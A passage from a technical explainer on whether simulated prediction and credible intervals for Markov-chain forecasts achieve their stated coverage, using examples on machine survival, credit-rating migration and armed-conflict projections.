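Even if the machines follow a Markov model with constant probabilities and the engineer's simulation has no programming errors, a 95% interval may contain the truth in more or fewer than 95% of cases. For Bayesian intervals, calibration depends on which cases go into the average, and for the other kinds it depends on how much data there is.

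### Coverage averaged over the prior

Imagine many banks whose true default probabilities vary exactly as the prior describes. Each bank observes 200 borrowers and calculates a 95% credible interval. Now group the banks by the number of defaults they saw. Within a group, Bayes' rule implies that the true probabilities follow the posterior for that number of defaults. The interval holds 95% of this posterior, so it contains the true value for 95% of the banks in the group. The same is true of every group, and therefore of all banks together. In symbols, with π(p) for the prior, I(k) for the interval after k defaults and m(k) for the overall probability of seeing k defaults,

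Σₖ ∫ P(k | p) π(p) 1[p in I(k)] dp = Σₖ m(k) × 0.95 = 0.95.

*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves this result and notes that it also holds for several parameters at once, if the average is over all of them. This covers transition matrices. The argument also works for prediction intervals, with the future outcome in place of p.

A real bank has only one true default probability, and *Coverage is not enough* (2026) points out that coverage at a fixed true value generally differs from the stated level, even when the posterior is exact. The difference can be large for the bank with 200 A-rated borrowers. Under the uniform prior on four states, its equal-tailed 95% interval after no defaults runs from 0.0125% to 1.8% a year.

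| True yearly default probability | Numbers of defaults for which the interval contains it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | none | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 82% |
| 0.2% | 0 or 1 | 94% |
| 1% | 0 to 4 | 95% |

The interval can never contain a default probability of 0.01%, because it always excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior. This hardly affects average coverage, since the uniform prior gives values below 0.0125% a probability of only 0.04%. But very safe borrowers may well have default probabilities this low. A bank that cares about such low values should use a prior that gives them more weight, or report the shortest interval, which runs from 0 to 1.5% after no defaults.

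The theorem also provides a test for software. The analyst draws a true matrix from the prior, simulates a log from it, calculates the interval and repeats this many times. If coverage isn't close to 95%, the code has an error. A deviation would not prove an error if the analyst drew the true matrices from the posterior for the actual data, although those matrices are more realistic. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) warns that Bayesian intervals should not be expected to have their stated coverage in that version of the test.

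### How large is a large sample?

Bootstrap and normal intervals need no prior, but their coverage is only approximate and approaches the stated level as the data accumulate. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains*, Teodorescu tested the bootstrap on short chains with three states. For each setting, he simulated 1,000 chains from a known transition matrix, drew 5,000 resamples per chain and counted how often the 90% interval contained the true probability of staying in the first state.

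| Observations in the chain | Coverage when the true probability is 0.4 | Coverage when it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 85.3% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 87.0% | 82.4% |

The 53% coverage arises because a short chain often contains no instance of a possible transition. A chain of 25 observations has about eight transitions out of each state. If the probability of staying is 0.1, the chance that none of the eight is a stay is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The estimate and every resample are then zero, as with the bank's unobserved defaults, and the interval shrinks to a single wrong value. Teodorescu also tried adding 1/√n to every estimated probability before rescaling the row and resampling. This raised coverage from 53.0% to 99.6%, well above the stated 90%, so these intervals are conservative.

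Calibration therefore depends on the number of transitions out of each state, which may be small even in a long log if the chain rarely moves. Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, studied a related problem, estimating the probabilities of the next state from a single chain. With k states and n observations, the error could be of order k²/n if the data were independent and the model had as many parameters. For chains with three or more states, the best achievable worst-case error is larger by a factor of order log(n/k²), because the chain may move very slowly. The extra factor disappears if the chain moves reasonably fast. These results concern the average error of the estimated probabilities, not the coverage of an interval.

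More data usually improves the coverage of plug-in prediction intervals, which ignore parameter uncertainty. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, report that under standard conditions the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That is reassuring for a forecast about one new machine, but the error can behave differently in a forecast for a whole cohort.

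Suppose the engineer estimates a one-year survival probability p from n machines and forecasts the number of survivors among m others. The process variance is mp(1−p), and the parameter variance is m²p(1−p)/n, which is m/n times as large. The true standard deviation is therefore √(1 + m/n) times the one in the plug-in interval. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a plug-in interval stated as 95% has a coverage of

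2Φ(1.96/√(1 + m/n)) − 1.

Coverage depends only on the ratio of cohort size to sample size. It is 94% if the cohort is a tenth the size of the sample, 83% if they are equal, and 45% if the cohort is ten times as large.

Manufacturers face this problem when they predict warranty claims. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a company put 10,000 units into service and 80 failed within 48 months. Managers wanted a prediction interval for the number of failures among the other 9,920 over the next year. The units that provide the data are also the ones to forecast, so a larger sample means more units to forecast. Tian, Meng and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the coverage of plug-in intervals does not approach the stated level as the sample grows.

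### Two wrong intervals for the same fleet

The fleet with the Beta(90, 10) distribution shows what happens over a longer horizon. For 50 machines, the full simulation has a mean of 18.27 survivors and a standard deviation of 6.57, against 17.43 and 3.37 for the plug-in forecast. Under a normal approximation, the plug-in 95% interval is

17.43 ± 1.96 × 3.37 = 10.83 to 24.04.

In standard deviations of the full distribution, these limits lie at (10.83 − 18.27)/6.57 = −1.13 and (24.04 − 18.27)/6.57 = 0.88. The coverage is

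Φ(0.88) − Φ(−1.13) = 0.81 − 0.13 = 0.68.

An interval stated as 95% therefore contains only about 68% of the outcomes. (The exact calculation gave about 70%.)

The opposite mistake is to calculate a correct interval for the expected share and read it as a prediction interval. Its half-width is 1.96 × 0.1135, where 0.1135 is the standard deviation from parameter uncertainty. The observed share among 50 machines has a variance of 0.0129 + 0.2190/50 = 0.0173, and so a standard deviation of 0.1315. The coverage is

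2Φ(1.96 × 0.1135/0.1315) − 1 = 2Φ(1.69) − 1 = 0.91.

With 10 machines, the variance is 0.0129 + 0.0219 = 0.0348, the standard deviation is 0.1865, and the coverage falls to 2Φ(1.19) − 1 = 0.77.

| Fleet size | Plug-in interval | Interval for the expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 77% |
| 50 | 68% | 91% |
| 500 | 28% | 95% |

Leaving out process uncertainty is worse than leaving out parameter uncertainty for a small fleet, and the reverse is true for a large one. All these figures are averages over the Beta(90, 10) distribution. The normal approximation is rough for 10 machines because the observed share can only be a multiple of 10%.

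With a single unit, such steps can raise the coverage well above the target. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* tested prediction sets on simulated data from a chain with four states. One method adds the most likely states to the set until their total probability reaches the target. For the next period, the most likely state has a probability of 0.895, 0.500, 0.722 or 0.653, depending on the present state. A set with a target of 50% therefore needs only one state, but the average coverage, weighted by how often the chain is in each state, is about 80%. This excess occurs even when the transition probabilities are correct, because no smaller set is available.

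### When the states are hidden

Much of the simulation evidence on intervals for transition probabilities comes from hidden Markov models, whose states can be observed only indirectly. If the engineer couldn't open the machines and only recorded whether each one ran quietly or noisily, wear would be a hidden state. The model would need transition probabilities and emission probabilities, such as the chance that a worn machine is noisy.

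Simons, Boverhof and Aarts (2024), in *The influence of observation sequence features*, tested Bayesian intervals for such models. Their simulated chains had three hidden states, with a 0.80 probability of staying in the current state and a 0.10 probability of moving to each of the others. They generated 500 sequences for each scenario, each with 250 to 8,000 observations, and used uniform priors.

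The 95% intervals for transition probabilities had an average coverage of 95% to 100% in almost all scenarios. The exception was the probability of staying in the same state when the observations gave little information about the state, for example when each state produced its typical signal 52% of the time and two other signals 24% each. Coverage was then still slightly below 95% with 8,000 observations, because the estimates were biased. Intervals for emission probabilities generally needed more than 500 observations to reach 95%. Simons and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 observations if the states are reasonably distinct. All their sequences came from the same transition matrix, so the study measures coverage for one fixed set of transition probabilities. The theorem about averages doesn't guarantee coverage in that case.

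Bacri, Berentsen and colleagues (2022), in *A gentle tutorial on accelerated parameter and confidence interval estimation*, compared 95% Wald intervals with profile-likelihood and bootstrap intervals. The profile-likelihood interval keeps every value of a parameter that fits the data nearly as well as the best estimate when the other parameters can adjust. The bootstrap simulates new series from the fitted model. Bacri and colleagues fitted models to 87 daily ratings by a tinnitus patient and to 240 counts of a fetal lamb's movements, then simulated from the fitted models to measure coverage. They also simulated longer series from matrices they chose. The table gives the coverage of the intervals for transition probabilities.

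| Observations and hidden states | Wald | Profile likelihood | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87, two states | 90% and 100% | 97% and 96% | 97% and 96% |
| 240, two states | 100% and 93% | 96% and 98% | 98% and 99% |
| 2,000, two states | 95% and 94% | 95% and 95% | 95% and 95% |
| 2,000, four states | 89% to 95% | not available | 93% to 96% |
| 5,000, four states | 93% to 97% | 90% to 100% | 94% to 97% |

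The bootstrap is the most reliable of the three, although its intervals are somewhat too wide for the short series. The profile intervals get worse with more states because the method treats the entries of a row one at a time, although they must sum to 1. The good results for short series slightly overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because Bacri and colleagues replaced simulated series that did not visit every state or for which the estimation failed. An analyst cannot replace a real series, and by the fitted probabilities, about 7% of 87-day series would never leave their first state.

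Forecasters need to know the coverage of their forecast intervals, but both studies measure coverage for parameters. If a forecast of an expected share depends on a single probability and always rises with it, as p¹⁰ does, its interval has the same coverage as the interval for that probability. If it depends on several probabilities, their errors can add up or cancel, so good intervals for each probability don't guarantee a good interval for the forecast. In the 87-day example, the Wald intervals for the long-run share of time in each state had only 86% coverage, lower than for any single transition probability.

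Faymonville and colleagues tested intervals for a quantity closer to a forecast, the probability that the next count in a series would be 1 or 2. For each setting, they simulated 500 series, with 100 to 5,000 observations in each, and calculated 95% intervals. In one of their processes, each count consists of the survivors from the previous count plus a random number of new arrivals. For this process, the correct model gave coverage of 93% with 100 observations and 96% with 5,000. Estimating the probability directly from the observed transitions gave 92% and 96%, but the intervals were more than three times as wide. With a wrong model, coverage fell from 44% with 100 observations to 12% with 5,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

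Even with the correct model, coverage could be low for a very rare event, a next count of exactly 10. With 100 observations, the basic bootstrap interval, which subtracts the resampled errors from the estimate, had 75% coverage. Coverage rose to 96% when the interval was taken directly from the percentiles of the resampled probabilities, which cannot fall below zero.

### Measuring calibration

In a simulation study, the analyst knows the true matrix. A forecaster who has only outcomes can still check calibration in several ways.

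A reliability curve plots actual against stated coverage at several levels, and a calibrated forecast would follow the diagonal. For the plug-in forecast of 50 machines, the 50% interval would contain about 27% of outcomes, the 80% interval 49% and the 95% interval 68%. Forecasters can draw the same curve for event probabilities. If 200 borrowers each had a stated default probability of 10% and 26 defaulted, the curve would have a point at 10% stated and 13% observed. With independent defaults, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points, so this is weak evidence against the forecast.

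The probability integral transform, or PIT, uses the whole forecast distribution instead of a few intervals. It is the forecast probability of a result no higher than the one observed, which a simulation estimates by the share of simulated results at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are right and the outcome is continuous, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counts move in steps, so their PIT values are uneven even for perfect forecasts. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a randomised version as a remedy. If P(y) is the forecast probability of at most y survivors and v is a random number between 0 and 1, the standard formula is

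u = P(y−1) + v × [P(y) − P(y−1)].

Suppose three machines each have a 50% chance of surviving. The cumulative probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 survivors are 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 and 1. If two machines survive, u is a random number between 0.5 and 0.875. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) uses a version without randomness, which spreads the observation evenly over this range. In a histogram with four bars, two thirds of the observation goes to the third bar and one third to the fourth.

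According to *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024), a U-shaped histogram suggests that the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle suggests that they are too wide, and a slope suggests that they are biased. *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations* (2021) compares projections by age group and county with the 2019 census. Its histogram has a hump in the middle and few values near 1, so the projections were somewhat too uncertain and their upper limits too high.

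A hump can also come from testing the model on the data used to fit it. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) explains that fitting pulls each forecast towards the observation it is then tested against, which moves PIT values towards one half. A flat histogram does not prove calibration either, according to *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform* (2013). For instance, if small and large fleets are equally common, 95% intervals that contain every outcome for small fleets and 90% of outcomes for large ones have the correct coverage on average, despite being miscalibrated for each group.

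A forecaster could also reach 95% coverage with useless intervals, by giving 0 to 50 survivors in 19 cases out of 20 and an absurd interval in the other. The interval score penalises both width and misses. For a 95% interval from l to u, it is the width u − l plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, where 40 is 2/0.05. Lower scores are better.

| Survivors among 50 | Full interval, 7 to 32 | Plug-in interval, 11 to 24 |
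|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 13 |
| 27 | 25 | 13 + 40 × 3 = 133 |

The plug-in interval scores better than the full interval whenever the outcome falls inside it. Over many fleets, however, its average score under the normal approximation would be worse, at about 58 compared with 31 for the full interval. One outcome is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

### Why ten years are not ten tests

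Even 20 independent outcomes provide only a rough check of coverage. If the true coverage is 90%, there is a 39% chance that at least 19 of the 20 outcomes fall inside the intervals. Successive years of one forecast provide much less information because an error in the survival probability affects every year and machines that failed early are still missing later.

For 50 machines with the Beta(90, 10) distribution, the correlation between the numbers of survivors after nine and ten years is 0.98, and between the numbers after five and ten years it is 0.88. If unusually few machines fail in the first few years, or the engineer's estimate of p is too low, the count may stay above the interval for the rest of the decade. Ten misses in a row, or ten successes, would therefore be close to a single piece of evidence.

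Forecasting separate fleets doesn't solve the problem if all the forecasts use the same estimate. Two fleets of 50 machines share the parameter variance, which is 32.2 of the total variance of 43.2, so the correlation between their survivor counts is 0.75. By the formula for correlated defaults, the average of 20 such fleets is only as informative as the average of 1.3 independent fleets.

A better test is to make a new forecast each year for the following year, using all the outcomes so far. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* defines its PIT values this way, conditioning each forecast on the earlier observations. If the model and prior are right and the forecaster updates the distribution of p every year, the randomised PIT values are independent, because each forecast already uses the information in the earlier errors. But ten such forecasts test only the one-year horizon. Testing ten-year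 forecasts properly requires many cohorts with separately estimated matrices, and at least ten years of waiting or old records.

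## What does the simulated interval leave out?

The machines in the last section behaved as the model assumed. In practice they may not, and forecasters typically find that more than 5% of outcomes fall outside their 95% prediction intervals. Chatfield gives five possible reasons: errors that don't follow a normal distribution, explanatory variables that need forecasts of their own, a wrongly chosen model, estimated parameters, and a model that changes over time. Drawing a new transition matrix for each run accounts only for uncertainty in the estimated parameters. Chatfield considers that uncertainty one of the smaller problems, except in samples of fewer than about 50 observations.

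Draper (1995) compared ten economic models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total forecast variance came from uncertainty about the future under the selected model. A 95% interval based on that part alone would be about 45% (√0.2) as wide as one based on the total variance. Under a normal approximation, it would contain the outcome about 62% of the time.

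### A bad year for every machine

Suppose an owner has 1,000 machines that each survive a year with probability 0.9 and otherwise fail permanently. If they fail independently, the number that survive ten years has a mean of 349 and a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.349 × 0.651) ≈ 15.

Suppose that the survival probability varies from year to year, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because some summers are hotter than others. The same weather affects all the machines. The expected share of survivors is the product of ten yearly probabilities, and its mean is still 0.9¹⁰ = 0.3487. The mean of its square is (0.9² + 0.05²)¹⁰ = 0.1254. Subtracting 0.3487² leaves a variance of 0.0038 and a standard deviation of 0.062, or 62 machines.

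Weather and independent failures together give a standard deviation of 64 machines. An interval that ignores the weather runs from 319 to 378 survivors and would contain the outcome only about 36% of the time. Coverage is even lower for a larger fleet, because independent failures average out, while the weather contributes 6.2 percentage points to the standard deviation of the surviving share whether the owner has 1,000 machines or 100,000.

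Observing more machines doesn't help much either, because each year provides only one observation of the weather. If the engineer has records of N machines in each of Y years, the variance of the estimated average survival probability is roughly

0.05²/Y + 0.09/(NY).

Adding machines reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast for 1,000 machines, calculated with the delta method. It includes the error in the estimated average.

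| Records | Ignoring the shared shocks | Including them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 1,000 machines a year | 22 | 109 |
| 5 years, 100,000 machines a year | 15 | 107 |
| 20 years, 1,000 machines a year | 17 | 77 |

Recording a hundred times as many machines reduces the true standard deviation by only 2, while recording four times as many years reduces it by 32. With more years, we can also better estimate how much the weather varies. But we still couldn't predict the weather in future summers, so the standard deviation would remain at 64 even with endless records.

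To include the shocks, the computer can draw a survival probability from a beta distribution each year and apply it to every machine. A mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 give Beta(31.5, 3.5). Yearly draws, which were a mistake when the survival probability was constant, are correct when it varies, as long as the computer draws the uncertain mean and standard deviation only once per run.

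With several states, adding a shock to the log-odds is easier. A normal shock with a standard deviation of 0.05/(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.56 gives about the same variation. The working and worn rows should share each month's shock, like any other input that affects both. The analyst also has to raise the central log-odds slightly, because the curvature of the log-odds scale would otherwise reduce average survival from 0.90 to about 0.89.

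Bad years may also come in runs. If the correlation between shocks in successive years is 0.5, and halves with each further year of separation, the shocks contribute a standard deviation of about 99 machines instead of 62. The simulation can include this by making each year's shock half of the previous one plus a new random part.

### Probabilities that drift

If the survival probability falls steadily, the forecast is too high on average. For example, if the probability drops by 0.01 a year, from 0.90 in the first year to 0.81 in the tenth, the expected number of survivors is 208 instead of 349. Adding yearly shocks around a constant mean of 0.9 does not fix this, because 208 is still more than two standard deviations below the centre of the resulting forecast distribution.

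One remedy is to model the log-odds as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is the previous year's plus a trend, drawn once per run, and a new normal shock. Every shock is permanent, so one in the first year affects survival in all ten years and one in the second year affects nine. For small shocks of equal size, the ten-year standard deviation is √(10² + 9² + … + 1²)/√10 = 6.2 times as large as when each shock lasts a year.

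Past data may not show whether shocks are permanent or fade over time. Chatfield describes two models that fitted the same series plausibly, one with permanent shocks and one that returned to a fixed mean. The series rose sharply near its end, and both models gave poor central forecasts. The model with permanent shocks gave much wider intervals, which were more realistic. The difference in width between the two models was larger than the effect of parameter uncertainty. Chatfield expects no method to succeed for sudden changes such as the 1973 oil crisis.

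Credit ratings show how much transition probabilities can change in a few years. *Confidence Sets for Continuous-time Rating Transition Probabilities* (Christensen, Hansen and Lando, 2004) estimates yearly default probabilities in two periods for American companies rated by Moody's. The years 1987 to 1991 included a recession and the savings and loan crisis, while 1995 to 1999 were calm. The table gives the estimates from an ordinary Markov model in basis points, with 95% intervals.

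| Rating | 1987–1991 | 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.31 to 1.0) | 0.0033 (0.0007 to 0.0077) |
| Baa | 5.1 (2.9 to 8.2) | 0.30 (0.05 to 0.82) |
| B | 482 (350 to 630) | 110 (74 to 150) |

The estimates for A-rated companies differ by a factor of almost 180, and the two intervals don't overlap for any of the three ratings. Each interval accounts only for sampling error within its own period. A bank that used the later interval to forecast defaults in the next recession would have been far too confident.

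In *Credit portfolio risk and probability of default confidence sets*, Trück and Rachev (2005) bootstrapped default probabilities from different years and found that the width of such intervals also varies with the business cycle. Changes in the transition matrices also substantially affected value-at-risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. According to *Conditional Credit Migrations*, a chapter of their later book, the risk of a credit portfolio can be several times higher in a downturn than in an expansion.

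### Forecasting the economy as well

A bank that let its transition probabilities depend on the economy would also need to forecast the economy. *A Markov approach to credit rating migration conditional on economic states* (Kalkbrener and Packham, 2024) models the economy and credit ratings in one Markov chain. The economy can be good, neutral or bad, and each possible change in the economy has its own matrix of rating transitions. A neutral economy has an 80% chance of staying neutral for another year, a 10% chance of becoming good and a 10% chance of becoming bad.

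In their numerical example, which is an illustration and not fitted to data, firms have one of three ratings or are in default. Firms with the worst rating have a yearly default probability of 2.5%. For 1,000 such firms in a neutral economy, the example implies these expected defaults:

| Economy next year | Probability | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 1 |
| Neutral | 80% | 16 |
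| Bad | 10% | 124 |

The average is 25 defaults. The bank gets a standard deviation of 4.9 if it treats the firms as independent, and 3.9 if it assumes that the economy stays neutral, which is the most likely outcome. The correct value is 34, because all the firms face the same economy. Conditioning on a forecast of the economy can therefore make the interval narrower without making the future more predictable. Chatfield mentions the need to forecast explanatory variables as one reason models that use them may predict no better than models without them.

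The remedy is to simulate one path of the economy per run and apply it to every firm. The economy's transition probabilities are uncertain too, so the computer should draw them once per run, for example from Dirichlet distributions. In the example, the economy is bad in 27% of years, so 30 years of records would contain about eight bad years. With so few bad years, the estimated 80% chance that a bad economy stays bad would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. Lowering or raising the estimate by one standard error changes the average length of a bad spell from five years to about three or 17, respectively.

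The model also explains why ratings alone do not follow a Markov chain. If the economy starts out neutral, a firm with the middle rating has an 84% chance of an upgrade when the economy becomes good and a 2% chance when it becomes bad. A recent upgrade is therefore evidence that the economy is good, and the state of the economy affects the firm's next rating. A bank that ignores the economy can use a long-run average matrix, but Kalkbrener and Packham show that the resulting default probabilities are too high in some economic states and too low in others.

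### When history matters

A firm's rating history can matter too. Fledelius, Lando and Nielsen (2004), in *Non-Parametric Analysis of Rating Transition and Default Data*, studied American companies that Moody's rated Baa1 between 1986 and 2002. The chance of a further rating change depended strongly on whether the last change had been an upgrade or a downgrade, but this effect disappeared after about 30 months. Moody's may be trying to avoid changes that it might soon have to reverse, or it may be spreading large downgrades over several small steps.

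Fledelius and colleagues also had to separate the effect of time since the last rating change from that of the economy. If most of the recently rerated firms in a sample were observed during a recession, their many downgrades may look like an effect of the recent rating change. The researchers therefore estimated transition rates as a function of both calendar time and time since the last change, then averaged over calendar time.

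Christensen and colleagues built the effect of past downgrades into a model that can be simulated. They split each of the ratings Baa, Ba, B and Caa into a normal state and a hidden "excited" state. A firm downgraded into one of these ratings enters the excited state. Later it may be upgraded, be downgraded again, default, or return to the normal state without a change in its rating. The process that includes the hidden states is still a Markov chain, although the sequence of observed ratings is not.

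Moves between hidden states cannot be counted directly, so the algorithm starts with a guess for the transition probabilities and uses it to calculate the expected number of moves of each kind, given the observed ratings. It then divides these expected counts by their row totals to get new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Christensen and colleagues got confidence sets from a bootstrap with 500 data sets per period, simulated from the fitted model. Every real firm had a simulated counterpart with the same starting state and the same length of observation. For 1987 to 1991, the yearly default probabilities in basis points were:

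| Rating | Ordinary model | Hidden-state model, normal | Hidden-state model, excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 (0.31 to 1.0) | 1.06 (0.51 to 2.0) | none |
| Baa | 5.1 (2.9 to 8.2) | 6.8 (3.5 to 13) | 11.5 (5.4 to 24) |
| B | 482 (350 to 630) | 334 (250 to 560) | 910 (550 to 1,300) |

Recently downgraded B firms were almost three times as likely to default as other B firms. The default probability of A-rated firms rose by nearly 80% even though the A rating has no excited state. A-rated firms usually default after a series of downgrades, and each downgrade now makes the next one more likely.

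In the calm period, the hidden states mattered even more for good ratings. The estimate for A rose from 0.0033 to 0.024 basis points, three times the upper limit of the ordinary model's interval. But the estimate for Baa firms in the normal state fell from 0.30 to 0.12. Most of the intervals became wider, partly because the larger model has more parameters.

These intervals still omit shared shocks, because the simulated firms move independently. Christensen and colleagues argue that transition rates fluctuated too little within each period to cause much correlation. They also consider the Basel Committee's proposed minimum default probability of 3 basis points conservative for the top three ratings, because the upper limit for A was 2 basis points in the worse of the two periods. That limit accounts for sampling error within that period, but a future period could be worse.

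Makova (2019), in *Bank-Sourced Credit Transition Matrices*, found similar problems in banks' own credit assessments. In monthly data from twelve banks on more than 20,000 large companies between 2015 and 2018, transitions depended on past states and changed over time.

Even without different histories, the time a unit has already spent in its state may matter. *Modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025) uses as a baseline a constant matrix in which a defaulted loan has a 5.4% chance of leaving default in the next period, however long it has been there. The average stay is therefore almost 19 periods, but the most common stay is a single period.

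This assumption can also make intervals too wide. The engineer's worn machines fail with probability 0.25 each month, so they last four months on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 months. If wear progresses more regularly, a gamma distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of two months may fit better. Under that distribution, 2% of newly worn machines would fail in the first month instead of 25%, and 4% would last more than eight months instead of 10%.

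To simulate this, the computer draws the parameters of a gamma distribution once per run, then draws a duration from that distribution each time a machine becomes worn. Alternatively, the engineer can divide wear into four hidden stages that each last a month on average. If machines leave each stage at a constant rate, the total duration has exactly this gamma distribution, and the model remains a Markov chain.

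### Machines that differ

Suppose half of the 1,000 machines have a yearly survival probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.85. The average in the first year is 0.9, but the expected number of survivors after ten years is

500 × 0.95¹⁰ + 500 × 0.85¹⁰ = 398,

compared with 349 in a model of identical machines. Weak machines fail early, so the survivors are increasingly the strong ones. Yearly survival among the remaining machines rises from 90% in the first year to 92.3% in the tenth.

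*Adapted Wasserstein Distance for Credit Risk* (2026) finds that a Markov chain of ratings slightly overstates defaults at long horizons and describes this as a known feature of models with constant probabilities. Lasting differences between firms with the same rating would cause such an overstatement.

These differences mainly shift the centre of the interval. With 500 machines of each kind, the standard deviation of the number of survivors is 14, compared with 15 for identical machines. Unlike shared shocks, differences between machines average out in a large fleet.

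If the engineer can identify the two kinds of machine, using a separate transition matrix for each kind solves the problem. Otherwise, the simulation can draw a survival probability for each machine from a beta distribution and keep it for that machine's whole life. Redrawing it every year would remove the effect, since weak machines would no longer stay weak. For machines already in service, the distribution should describe the current survivors, not the original fleet.

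A simulation can combine these remedies if it draws each quantity at the right time:

| Quantity | Possible distribution | When to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, trend and size of shocks | Dirichlet for a row, normal for a trend | Once per run |
| Shared shock | Normal on the log-odds scale | Once per period, for all units |
| State of the economy | Markov chain | One path per run, for all units |
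| A unit's own survival probability | Beta | Once per unit |
| Time spent in a state | Gamma | Once per visit |

### When a remedy makes matters worse

Adding a random effect for each year can make the interval worse if the engineer has only a few years of data. Suppose the records cover three years, with 50 machines in each. To estimate the variance of the shocks, the engineer calculates the variance of the three yearly survival rates and subtracts 0.09/50 = 0.0018, the variance expected from independent failures.

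If the true standard deviation of the shocks is 0.05, there is about a one in three chance that nothing remains after the subtraction. The engineer would then report an interval without shocks and believe that the data had ruled them out. If there are no shocks, there is still about a 10% chance that the estimated standard deviation is 0.048 or more, which would make the interval for a fleet of 1,000 about four times too wide.

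Without the subtraction, a simulation that moves every machine at random counts the independent failures twice. With 50 machines a year and true shocks with a standard deviation of 0.05, the observed survival rates have a standard deviation of about 0.066. That figure already includes the variation from independent failures, and the simulation adds it again when it moves each machine.

More machines per year make the yearly rates more precise, but three years are still too few to estimate how much the rate varies from year to year. If the yearly rates are exact and roughly normal, an estimated standard deviation of 0.05 from three years gives a 95% interval of 0.026 to 0.31 for the true standard deviation. The upper limit is impossible, since a probability with a mean of 0.9 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.3. The same estimate from 20 years would give an interval of 0.038 to 0.073.

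When data are this scarce, a prior based on similar fleets is more useful than an estimate from three years. The engineer can also publish the forecast for several assumed shock sizes, to show that the width of the interval depends on an assumption. With shocks of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.10, the standard deviation of the number of survivors among 1,000 machines is 34, 64 and 127.

Extra states and explanatory variables also leave less data for each estimate. Christensen and colleagues would have had to estimate 462 transition probabilities if they had used all 21 of Moody's ratings, so they merged the ratings into seven groups, which reduced the number to 56. They added no excited states for the top three groups because too few firms had been downgraded into them. Fledelius and colleagues divided their data into 190 periods and 50 lengths of stay, which left many of the 9,500 combinations with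 no firms. They filled the gaps by smoothing over neighbouring combinations and chose the amount of smoothing by eye.

A better fit to past data does not prove that the extra detail helps. Chatfield reports that, for neural networks fitted to airline data, the standard deviation of the forecast errors was about twice that of the errors on the data used for fitting. The ratio was even larger for more complicated networks, which fitted better but forecast worse.

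Instead of choosing one model, the analyst can give each plausible model a weight and select one at random at the start of each run. Suppose the engineer gives equal weight to constant survival and to the steady decline from 0.90 to 0.81. The 95% interval for the number of survivors is then about 186 to 373. The results form two groups, around 208 and 349, and almost no runs end between 250 and 300. The engineer should therefore publish the whole distribution as well as the interval. The weights depend partly on judgement, and even a long list of models can miss the outcome, as Draper's ten did.

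## How have published forecasts fared against what happened?

Researchers have tested long-range forecasts thoroughly for armed conflict, and there are a few such tests in ecology.

### A forecast of war to 2050

In 2011 a Norwegian team led by the political scientist Håvard Hegre published probabilities of armed conflict for every country and every year up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) places each country in one of three states each year: no conflict, minor conflict or major conflict. A country is in conflict if fighting between its government and an organised opponent kills at least 25 people in a year, and the conflict is major if at least 1,000 die.

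The transition probabilities come from a multinomial logistic regression fitted to the years 1970 to 2009. No conflict is the reference state, and the linear formulas, η₁ for minor and η₂ for major conflict, include infant mortality, education, population size and age structure, oil, ethnic divisions, conditions in neighbouring countries and the country's own recent conflicts. Each country therefore has its own transition matrix, which changes every year. The following rows, with invented coefficients, show how this works:

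| Country's situation this year | η₁ | η₂ | No conflict next year | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At peace, with peaceful neighbours | −3.5 | −5.5 | 96.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| At peace, with a neighbour at war | −3.0 | −5.0 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| In minor conflict | 0.5 | −1.5 | 34.8% | 57.4% | 7.8% |

One run of the simulation goes like this:

1. Draw a set of regression coefficients from their estimated joint distribution.
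2. Calculate every country's transition probabilities for the first year.
3. Draw every country's new state at random.
4. Update the conflict histories and the neighbours' conflicts, and move the other predictors to their projected values for the next year.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 2050.

The computer ran the simulation 18,000 times, according to the University of Oslo's *A more peaceful world awaits*. A country's forecast probability of conflict in a given year is the share of runs in which it is in conflict that year. With so many runs, the Monte Carlo error of a 10% probability is about 0.2 percentage points.

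Each run also gives the share of the world's countries in conflict, and the percentiles of that share across runs form a band around the global forecast. The band is a prediction interval because the runs differ both in their coefficients and in which wars break out by chance. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), a simulated war in one country raises the risk in its neighbours the following year. This makes the band wider than it would be if countries were independent.

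The projections of education and infant mortality came from the United Nations and IIASA, an Austrian research institute. PRIO reports that even a pessimistic projection led to a forecast of a clear decline in conflict. That is a useful check on the inputs, but it doesn't test whether richer and better-educated countries will continue to be more peaceful, as they were in the 1970–2009 data used for the model.

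The main forecast was that the share of countries with an internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, or from about 25 to 12 of roughly 170 countries. *Our world* (2014) forecast that only two countries would have a conflict with 1,000 or more deaths a year.

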